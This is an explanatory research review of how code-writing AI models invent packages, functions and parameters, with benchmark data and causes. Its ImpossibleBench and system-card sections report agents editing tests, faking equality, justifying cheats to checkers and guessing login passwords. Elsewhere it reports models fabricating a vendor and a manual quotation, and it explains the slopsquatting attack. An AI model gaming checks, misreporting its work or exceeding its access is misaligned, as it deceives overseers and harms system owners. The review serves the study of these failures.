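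The models behind these figures had no tools and wrote from memory. Unlike a coding agent, they could not search a registry, try to install a package or run their code. They are also not the newest or strongest models. The latest dates from March 2026, two are their makers' smaller and cheaper versions, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. The 3.6% to 5.0% range is therefore best read as an estimate of how often a model's first, unchecked guess at a package name is wrong.

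### How a better check lowered the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. For those versions, Churilov compared the names with package lists published by Spracklen and colleagues, which were older than the models' responses. For the November 2026 version, Churilov looked up the names on the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate sources for the registry both lacked it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. For names that existed, Churilov compared when the package first appeared with the date of the response.

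Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, but the live lookup was not the main reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import lines in which the module's name differed from its package's name, as with `sklearn`. Another 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The remaining 12 were 11 uncertain cases and one spelling variant.

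Churilov's table of mismatched names covers about 1,157 common modules, so correct imports of rarer ones still count as inventions, which probably makes the measured rates somewhat too high. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which could make their rates lower than they would be on fresh requests.

The corrected data contain 2,282 different invented names, and 104 of them appear in the output of all five models. These shared names are under 5% of the total but account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ by only one character from the name of a registered package. Spracklen and colleagues found that most invented names come from a single model. That finding describes the many rare names, but a user of almost any model might also encounter the few common ones.

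### Invented functions and parameters

A program typically makes many calls to each package it imports, so getting the package name right is not enough. Cipollone and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements, testing 13 models on PyTorch and two numerical libraries, NumPy and SciPy. In their most realistic test, they took code from GitHub and removed a call to the library. The model had to fill in the missing call, given the surrounding code, a description of the function and the library's version. The researchers had catalogued the functions in 29 versions of the three libraries, so a program could check whether the model's answer was correct, real but different from the original, real only in another version, or absent from all of them.

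The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three libraries. Function rates are shares of the gaps the model had to fill, and parameter rates are shares of the parameters it wrote. The parameter rates come from a related test that supplied the function's name.

| Model | Invented function | Real but different function | Invented parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2–15.6% | 10.2–20.1% | 2.5–5.4% |
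| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6–11.3% | 8.9–11.6% | 2.1–4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0–11.8% | 7.9–13.1% | 2.7–4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5–3.7% | 5.1–13.0% | 2.4–5.0% |

PyTorch had the highest rate of invented functions for all four models. Functions that exist only in another version were rare, at about 1% or less.

The tests again gave the models no tools and did not let them reason before answering. The figures also cover only functions and parameters that had changed between versions, which are the hardest to remember. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on the parts of the libraries that had stayed the same and 86% on those that had changed.

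The newest of these models invent names much less often. In another test, models had to name a function given only its description and the module that contained it. For PyTorch, GPT-5 answered with a name that had never existed 38.5% of the time. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did so 6.7% of the time.

In all three libraries, GPT-5.5 chose a real but different function more often than it invented one. In NumPy, the rates were 13.0% and 1.2%. Some of the different functions may have worked, because the test accepted only the one the original programmer had used. But a wrong one is harder to catch than an invented name, since Python will run it. As models improve, users may complain less about invented functions and more about real ones that give the wrong answer.

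The models improved less on parameters. When they had to list all of a function's parameters from memory, even GPT-5.5 invented 6% to 16% of them, depending on the library. In ordinary code it invented 2% to 5%, probably because a programmer rarely needs every parameter and the model can keep to the ones it has learned best. A few of the parameters counted as invented may be valid, because the function passes them on to another function, as `get` does with `timeout`.

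### Slopsquatting

An invented function normally stops the program with an error. An invented package can be more harmful, because anyone can publish a real package under its name. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks models for code on many topics, collects the names of packages that do not exist, and publishes malicious code under some of them. If a model later suggests one of these packages to a programmer who installs it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

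The attacker needs no access to the model and no contact with the victim. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov's 199,840 responses cost about $1,160, so a search for names on a similar scale would probably cost about the same. The attack is practical because some invented names recur, and a name that comes back every time, or from every model, will reach more people than one that appeared by chance. Once an attacker has registered the name, checking only that the package exists no longer gives any protection.

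The registries block some of the invented names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team the earlier list of names that all the models had invented, the team replied that its rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. On npm, four of the 16 shared names in the corrected list have a prefix that belongs to the developers of Ember, a web framework, so outsiders cannot register them.

Churilov checked all 2,282 invented names about six months after the models had produced them and found that somebody had registered 25, or 1.1%. At least one of these had contained malware, which npm removed. Another 22 had files that Churilov did not inspect, so their purpose is unknown. They may not be malicious, since researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers away.

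Churilov could test whether publishing invented names encourages attackers because the list of names shared by all five models had been public by mistake since 30 April 2026. By November, one of the 104 names on the corrected list had been registered, as had 24 of the 2,178 names that had stayed private, or about 1% of each group. The registered name from the published list led to an empty package. The groups were too small for the study to detect anything but a large effect. If the normal rate is 1%, publication would have had to raise it to about 10% for the study to detect the increase reliably.

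The number of registrations does not measure how many people installed the packages. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other software came to depend on it. Models can also suggest names that once belonged to malware, even after PyPI or npm has removed it. Churilov found at least 23 such names among the models' suggestions.

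## What models do when the request names something that does not exist

In the studies of invented packages, the model made up the false name, but sometimes the user supplies it, as in the request for the unpublished npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`. The assistant should then point out the mistake. Ordinary coding tests cannot show whether models do this, because all their tasks have solutions.

### A test made of impossible requests

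Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no code can satisfy, in six programming languages, and recorded why for each one. Some are impossible in theory. One asks for a program that always takes two locks in the same order, but also requires one thread to take lock A first and another to take lock B first. Others name a plausible package, compiler setting or standard library function that doesn't exist, such as the Rust package `serde_ultra`. A smaller group includes misspelled names of real packages and familiar problems changed so that the textbook answer is wrong.

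The researchers added 91 solvable requests to catch models that refuse everything. Each differs from an impossible request by a small edit, such as replacing the fictional package with a real one.

Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each request once, without tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown the recorded reasons and graded the 6,137 responses. Its grades matched a person's on 94% of a sample of 138 responses, though that figure may be slightly too high because the person re-examined every disagreement before settling the final grades.

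The models answered 54% of the impossible requests with ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on something false. They refused 31%. The other 15% of responses were neither refusals nor ungrounded code but were still acceptable, such as those that silently corrected a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 wrote ungrounded code least often, at 23%, and CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023, wrote it most often, at 90%.

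The models refused only one of the 1,547 requests that had a real solution. They answered 95% correctly and invented something in the remaining 5%.

### Larger models know more theorems, but still accept false names

The researchers compared models by their number of parameters, which are the learned values inside a model. The table shows how often models of each size wrote ungrounded code.

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent things | npm and Rust packages only |
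|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, has 671 billion parameters and wrote code for all 22 requests that named a fictional npm or Rust package.

These groups differ in more than size. The smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, while the largest are from 2025 and 2026. The researchers also ran all the models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which can lower their quality. The correlation with size was clear for theoretical impossibilities (−0.71, p = 0.002) but weaker for nonexistent things (−0.47, p = 0.059).

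OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because they share a training recipe. The 120-billion-parameter model failed on 26% of the theoretical requests, and the 20-billion-parameter model on 30%. When the request named something that does not exist, they failed 80% and 79% of the time, so the extra size made almost no difference there.

MiniMax-M3, which reasons at length before it answers, was the only model to do much better on requests that named nonexistent things. It failed on 31% of them, and on half of those for fictional npm and Rust packages. But on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered. When the researchers gave it eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of the 28.

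But reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, wrote ungrounded code for 68% of the impossible requests. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and does not reason first, did so for 37%.

### Ordinary-looking requests are the riskiest

Models handled misspelled package names correctly 86% of the time, but they wrote code for fictional npm packages 94% of the time. The rate of writing such code was 87% for fictional Rust packages, 63% for fictional Python packages and 33% for nonexistent parts of Java's libraries. A misspelled name closely resembles a real one that the model has seen many times, whereas a fictional name like `express-fastrouter` resembles many real npm packages but isn't an obvious misspelling of any of them.

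The wording around the task seems to matter too. Each request was written in one of ten styles. Models wrote ungrounded code for 64% of the requests phrased as examples for internal documentation, but for only 43% of those from someone who claimed to be learning the language, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). The rates were in between for requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a "tech lead". Dasu and colleagues conclude that models comply more when the work sounds routine and already approved. The evidence for this is limited because different styles were used with different tasks.

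The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in results, and the choice of model explained 15%. For 33 of the requests, at least 16 of the 17 models wrote ungrounded code. Switching from the worst of these models to the best would eliminate most of the theoretical mistakes, but almost none of the failures that matter for slopsquatting.

### Confident and hedged answers

Sixteen models wrote ungrounded code in response to the `dotenv-vault-lite` request. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, a usage example, a list of configuration options and a TypeScript version. It also gave a good security tip, to keep the settings file out of version control, but it made up everything it said about the package.

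Dasu and colleagues call this confident fabrication, and it accounted for 66% of the ungrounded responses. In another 19%, the model said the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway (hedged compliance). In 13% it solved a different problem without saying so (task substitution), and in about 2% it produced placeholders, repetition or nothing. These shares are approximate, because the grader and the person agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases they both judged ungrounded.

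The three best models included warnings in 29% of their ungrounded responses, compared with 4% for CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a doubtful request before they learn to act on the doubt. The data fit that account, but the study compared different models rather than following one through training.

Running the code would not expose all of these failures. In about 47% of them, the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, which would normally cause an error. In another 43%, the code uses only real packages and functions, and the falsehood is in a comment, a function's name or the explanation. For example, a model can write ordinary working code and label it as the fictional algorithm the user requested.

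### Is it reasonable to trust the user?

One could object that these requests are unfair, because programmers often use packages that a model has never seen, either because they are private to a company or because they are newer than the training cutoff. An assistant without access to the registry has some reason to believe a user who says that the team uses a certain package, and refusing would irritate users who were right. The high failure rate for internal documentation partly fits this objection, since private packages are most likely in internal projects.

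These models wrongly refused only one solvable request in 1,547, so they could probably question many more requests before it became a nuisance. This only partly answers the objection, because the solvable requests name real packages that a model may well know, such as Rust's `serde`. The objection is about real packages that are obscure or new, and these results don't show how often a more suspicious model would reject those.

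The hedged answers are harder to judge. When an answer includes a warning that a package probably doesn't exist, trust in the user cannot fully explain why it also includes code for that package. But "I don't know this package, but if it works like similar ones, the code would be this" can be a helpful answer, even though it counts as a failure under the grading rules. Counting all the hedged answers as acceptable would lower the failure rate from 54% to about 44%.

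The objection is weakest against details that models add themselves. Asked about the fictional package `@secure-io/sanitize`, MiniMax-M3 said that it came from Microsoft. When a request relied on a false claim about Intel processors, gpt-oss 120B made up a quotation from Intel's manual to support it. The users had not mentioned Microsoft or quoted the manual. A model can take a user's word that a package exists without inventing evidence for it, and an invented vendor makes the user less likely to check. Trusting the user also doesn't justify writing code that claims to do what a theorem rules out.

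### False premises and closed models

The study tested no closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its rates may not apply to the assistants that most programmers use. It collected one answer per request, which is enough for the averages but doesn't show whether a second attempt would have produced a refusal. The requests came from templates, and real users may phrase theirs differently.

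The closest evidence from real users comes from requests that assume the assistant has an ability it lacks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming conversations of this kind and found an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot", in 31% of them. The rate was 63% when users wanted something other than text and 25% when they assumed internet access. The count relied on set phrases, so it missed corrections worded differently.

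BullshitBench, a test created by Peter Gostev, does cover closed models. It consists of 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology. According to Steel, which runs a site of AI leaderboards, 40 of them are about software, and plausible but nonexistent frameworks are among the techniques. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports how often each model clearly rejected the premise:

| Model | Clear rejection |
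|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (open-weight) | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 13% |

DeepSeek V3.2 was in both studies and refused 31% of Dasu and colleagues' requests, so BullshitBench was no easier for that model. This suggests that some closed models would do much better than DeepSeek on impossible coding requests too. The comparison is indirect because most BullshitBench questions are not about software and none requires working code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, whose verdicts agreed about 80% of the time. Extra reasoning made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense.

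Anthropic has a test that distinguishes a model's lack of knowledge from its tendency to go along with the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes asking about each false premise directly ("Does X exist?") and also in a way that takes it for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, followed by Mythos 5, and both beat Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives Mythos Preview's score at the time as 80%, compared with 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions test general factual knowledge, so the scores don't measure how often models fail this way when writing code.

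### When the tests contradict the specification

None of these models had tools. An agent that tried and failed to install `dotenv-vault-lite` would have good evidence that the request was impossible, but it might still look for a way to appear successful.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied this behaviour by giving agents tests that contradict the written task. They adapted tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicts another, so no consistent program can pass both. They told the agents to follow the written task, to stop if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests, so any agent that passed must have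 cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. When two tests required the same error code to equal different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. A check for invented references would miss this, because the class exists and the code runs.

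*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used ImpossibleBench, left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken their test files, for example by stopping them from compiling. An agent that edits such a file may be trying to repair it, so the original rates on those tasks are harder to interpret.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the simpler tasks. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

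The setup also pressured the agents by returning failed attempts and asking for another. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on the lack of an accepted way to stop, and developers can provide one. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

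Models sometimes gave convincing explanations for cheating. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django, a web framework, from using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The model passed the test and justified the result as "backward compatibility". A second model, checking for cheating, accepted that explanation. On the SWE-bench tasks, such checkers caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating.

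### Newer agents on impossible tasks

Anthropic has tested newer models on its own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating, according to *Section 4a* of the outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, or 37.5% when discouraged. These problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the results do not show how much models have improved since 2025.

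Agents cheat much less often on ordinary, solvable tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) checked for rule-breaking in passed tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It found none among 68 passed tasks for GPT-6 Astra, two among 67 for Claude Fable 5.1 and ten among 78 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat, so a low rate on these tasks is weak evidence of what it would do if no honest solution existed.

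Models did worse on a different kind of impossible task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tasks in which the model reached a login screen but had no password. In every run, every Claude model tested tried to guess one. Some of the training tasks had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments because they encouraged or allowed cheating. The company also lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of its main automated check on model behaviour.

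## Why models produce plausible names for things that do not exist

A language model generates probable tokens without looking names up, so it can always produce a name that doesn't exist. That alone doesn't explain why models produce false names for some functions and hardly ever for others, or why they so rarely output "I don't know" instead of a name. Researchers have proposed five explanations: libraries name things in regular ways, some functions barely appear in the training data, libraries change, training rewards guessing, and models fail to detect that a name is unfamiliar. Several of these can contribute to the same mistake.

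### Names that follow the rules

Programmers name functions by convention. For example, functions in Amazon's and Microsoft's packages for controlling cloud services tend to start with `get_` if they fetch something and `delete_` if they remove something. A model that has learned the convention gives high probability to any name that fits it, whether or not the library contains that name.

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, give an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The program breaks off at `client.`, just after the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment". The correct function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. CodeGemma-7B, a small open model from Google, called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which doesn't exist. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the steps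 are easy to follow:

1. `get` is very probable after `client.`, because many calls start that way and the comment begins with "Get". It is also correct.
2. `_latest` is probable next, because it follows the comment. The real name continues with `_compose`, so this is where the model goes wrong.
3. `_upgrade` and `_details` follow from the comment in the same way.
4. An opening bracket is now probable, because the name looks complete. The model goes on to fill in parameters such as `cluster_name`, again in the usual style.

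Suppose that at the second step `_latest` has a probability of 50% and `_compose`, which continues the real name, has 10%. The full real name then has a probability of at most 10%, however likely the rest of it is after `_compose`. If the model writes `_latest`, it can't produce the real name in that attempt, because it can only add to the end.

If this explanation is right, invented names should consist of real parts in a plausible order, and they often do. Dasu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M3, given a request that had a good solution, called `delayedRun` on Java's `CompletableFuture`, a class for tasks that finish later. The class has methods `delayedExecutor` and `runAsync`, but no `delayedRun`.

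The same habit also produces correct names. In another of Jain and colleagues' tasks, the comment is "Add a user to an IAM group" and the function is `add_user_to_group`, so a model could get the name right by following the comment. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a tension between hallucination and generalisation, since a model must go beyond its training examples to be useful. A model that never composed names would invent fewer functions, but it would also miss real ones it could have worked out.

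Regular naming explains what invented names look like, but not why the model falls back on convention when it could have learned the real name.

### Functions that models have rarely seen

A model may invent a function name because the real one appeared too few times in its training data for the model to learn it. Jain and colleagues tested this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Azure function. Each task gives the import lines, the variables and a comment describing the call, and leaves the model to write the call. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They called a function rare if it appeared up to 10 times, and common if it appeared more than 100 times.

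A call counted as valid if it named a suitable function and supplied parameters that the function accepts. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Common functions | 11 to 100 appearances | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 88% | 53% | 12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

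All the models did well on common functions and badly on rare ones. General programming skill helped surprisingly little. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained Python problems, GPT-4o scored 90% and DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 52%, but on rare cloud functions their scores were only four points apart. A programmer can solve a HumanEval problem by reasoning but can't deduce the name Microsoft gave a function.

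The researchers classified five models' failed calls to rare functions. For each model, more than half of these failures were calls to something that doesn't exist. For GPT-4o, such calls made up about a third of all its calls to rare functions. Its other failures were mostly calls to the right function with the wrong parameters, and sometimes to a real function that did the wrong job.

If missing knowledge causes these failures, supplying the knowledge should prevent them. The researchers tried this with StarCoder2-3B by putting information about the correct function into the prompt. These figures cover all 622 tasks:

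| Information in the prompt | Valid calls |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Function's name | 53% |
| Name and description | 53% |
| Name and list of parameters | 87% |
| Full documentation | 89% |

This supports the explanation, but it also shows that the model lacks more than the name. When given only the name, it still got nearly half of the calls wrong, presumably because a model that has rarely seen a function doesn't know its parameters either.

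When the researchers gave GPT-4o one page of documentation per task, but the wrong page half the time, its rate of valid calls to rare functions rose from 39% to 48%, while its rate for common functions fell from 94% to 55%. Irrelevant text in the prompt led it to stop using many common functions that it had previously called correctly. The same sensitivity may help explain why models accept a fictional package when the user names it, since the user's message is also part of the prompt.

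CloudAPIBench has two weaknesses as a test of rarity. Rare functions are often new, so the effects of rarity and age are hard to separate. The counts are also approximate, because the researchers matched functions by name in files that seemed to concern the right cloud service. They did choose functions with different numbers of required parameters in each group, so rare functions shouldn't look hard merely because they need more parameters.

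The models date from 2024, and newer ones have surely learned more cloud functions. But some 2026 results fit the same pattern. Churilov found that 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages mentioned in answers to Stack Overflow questions were invented, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for requests that a language model had written from package descriptions. The model-written requests covered a wider range of tasks, so they probably led models to less familiar packages more often. They may also have echoed the descriptions closely enough to suggest package names, which would be another effect of regular naming.

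### Libraries that change

A model can also learn a function well and still be wrong because the library has since changed. In the simplest version of this explanation, the training cutoff is the cause, so models should do badly on anything changed after their cutoff and well on anything changed before it.

Models also do badly on library changes from before their training cutoff. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries. The changes are mostly from 2021 to 2023, so the models tested could have seen both the old and the new code. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests run the answer with that version installed. In one problem, the model has to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing width with a parameter called `bw`, which that version had replaced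 with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

The leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, solved about half of the problems. Some of the failures must be ordinary code errors rather than uses of the wrong version. Newly added features were the hardest, with success rates of 25% to 50%, compared with 55% to 65% for functions that had kept their names but changed their behaviour.

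Cipollone and colleagues tested the cutoff more directly by comparing functions that changed between versions with functions that stayed the same. Every library version in the test was released before the models' training data ended, in December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models still did worse on the functions that had changed, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. For Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, it grew from 5.6 points in the oldest version to 11.5 in the newest. Performance on unchanged functions stayed level, so the newer versions weren't simply harder.

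Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version existed when the models were trained. A function renamed a month before the cutoff appears under its new name in a few projects and under its old name in thousands, so much of the problem is that the new name is rare in the training data. The cutoff probably matters too. In models whose cutoff fell between the versions, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

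Training data also mixes code from many library versions, usually without version labels. A model could in principle learn the differences, but with reasoning switched on, telling GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 the PyTorch version raised their scores on changed functions by only 1.7 to 2.8 points. For newer versions, scores fell at almost the same rate across three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, the largest with 397 billion parameters, although the larger models scored higher throughout.

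The mixing is clearest in parameters. When GPT-5 had to list a function's parameters for a given version, 7% to 12% of those it listed belonged to a different version, depending on the library. For GPT-5.5, the share was 4% to 6%. Function names from the wrong version were rare, so outdated knowledge accounts for very few of the invented functions in these three libraries.

Models can keep writing code for the old version of a library even when the prompt describes the change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly older open ones, on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models' training cutoffs. Each prompt described a change and asked for a program that used the new or updated function. About 75% of the programs adopted the change at least in part, and only 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised that share to 66%.

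Ashik and colleagues present this as a conflict between what the model learned in training and what is in the prompt. Their breakdown of the errors only partly supports this. Among the programs that failed to adopt the change, 16% used the old function, while 42% left out what the prompt required. Also, 97 of the 270 changes were new functions, which had no earlier version for the model to have learned. Many of these models may just have been poor at following documentation.

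### Rewards for guessing

Rarity and change explain why a model doesn't know a name, but not why it makes one up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, one part about the first stage of training and the other about what follows.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

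The reasoning goes back to a statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, then about 20% of future sightings will probably be of new species. Many single sightings suggest that the sample has missed a lot. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, there are probably many others the model has never seen. The model has learned to write statements about birthdays, so it will also write them for people whose birthdays it has not seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong.

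The more general argument turns a model that generates statements into one that classifies them. We can take any statement and call it valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. We then test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from reality. The paper argues that δ is small after pretraining. Suppose there are 100 plausible false function names for every real one, and the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. If δ is zero, at least 19% of the names the model generates will be false. A model that can't distinguish real names from false ones will therefore produce false ones, even if its training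 data contained no mistakes.

Function names follow patterns that birthdays don't, so the birthday estimate doesn't apply directly to code. A model can get `add_user_to_group` right without having seen it. The estimate fits best where a name is arbitrary, or where the developers chose one of several equally natural names.

Invention is still avoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent anything. Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that this works poorly because most tests reward guessing.

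Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing a name correctly. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then

- a guess earns p points on average
- "I don't know" earns 0

Guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero, even if the model is 95% sure that it will be wrong.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A guess then earns on average

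p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt gives p > t. Guessing now raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and a model that is 30% sure would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

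Coding tests normally give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench among several widely cited benchmarks that score this way. A program that calls an invented method fails its tests, but so does one that stops with a comment saying the method's name is unknown. A guess might be right, and the chance can be quite good when names follow a regular pattern.

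Gao and colleagues point to another gap in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers, which contain the right name but don't show which names the model must avoid.

If training teaches models to guess in general, those that accept impossible requests should also make things up more often on ordinary ones. Dasu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the two across 17 models. This is weak evidence for the incentive argument, because old and small models did badly on both kinds of request, and their more limited knowledge could also explain that. The ImpossibleBench results fit the argument somewhat better, since GPT-5 cheated far less when it was allowed to stop and flag the task.

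Scoring can't fully explain the invented names, though. GPT-5.5 invents PyTorch functions much less often than GPT-5, and nothing suggests that coding tests came to penalize uncertainty less between the two. When a model trains with tools, ordinary pass-or-fail scoring also rewards checking, because an agent that looks up the right method usually scores higher than one that guesses. The argument that scoring encourages guessing therefore applies best to models that write from memory. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and comparing how many names they invent.

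### Failing to notice an unfamiliar name

A model can decline to guess only if something in it distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces text, have found signals that do this. They look for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found features in Google's open Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar athletes, films, cities and songs, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. By artificially strengthening these features, the researchers could make a model refuse to answer questions about something it knew, or invent details about something it didn't.

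Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline questions are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Errors can occur when a name is familiar but the model lacks the information requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Anthropic's researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal.

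*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the same choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The experiments on Gemma and Claude used people, places and creative works, so they don't show that similar features exist for packages or functions. If they do exist, they could explain names like `@opentelemetry/auto`, where the very familiar first part might suppress the uncertainty that the whole name should produce. Researchers could check this by measuring the same features while a model reads real and invented package names.

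Indirect evidence from code suggests that models carry some information about what they know. Jain and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a call by the lowest probability it gave to any token in the function's name. Calls with higher confidence were more often valid, across a range of models. In the Azure example, a low probability for `_latest` would have been a warning. However, this confidence is measured from outside the model, which doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. When models warn that a package may not exist and then write code for it anyway, they fail to act on information they have expressed.

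In another experiment, Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each stating the version. The model could reason before it answered, but it never searched. Without the tool, it got roughly a fifth of the calls to changed functions wrong in the same test, so searching could have helped. The instructions probably discouraged searching, because they told the model to output only the missing code. Even so, the result is a problem for any system that relies on the model to decide when to look something up.

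Models may also have less opportunity to express uncertainty when writing code than when answering questions. A model asked about an unfamiliar athlete can simply answer "I don't know." But after `client.` in a program, nearly every probable continuation is a method name. A model trained to decline questions might not have learned an equivalent response there, but an experiment comparing the two settings would be needed to establish this.

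### Why models catch typos but accept good fictions

Models usually correct a misspelled package name in a prompt but write code for a fictional package whose name looks plausible. Much of this difference is explained by how often a name appears in the training data and whether it follows naming conventions. The correct spelling of a real package's name is common enough in the training data to be the most probable continuation. A fictional name such as `express-fastrouter` is already in the prompt and fits the usual pattern for add-ons to the web framework Express.

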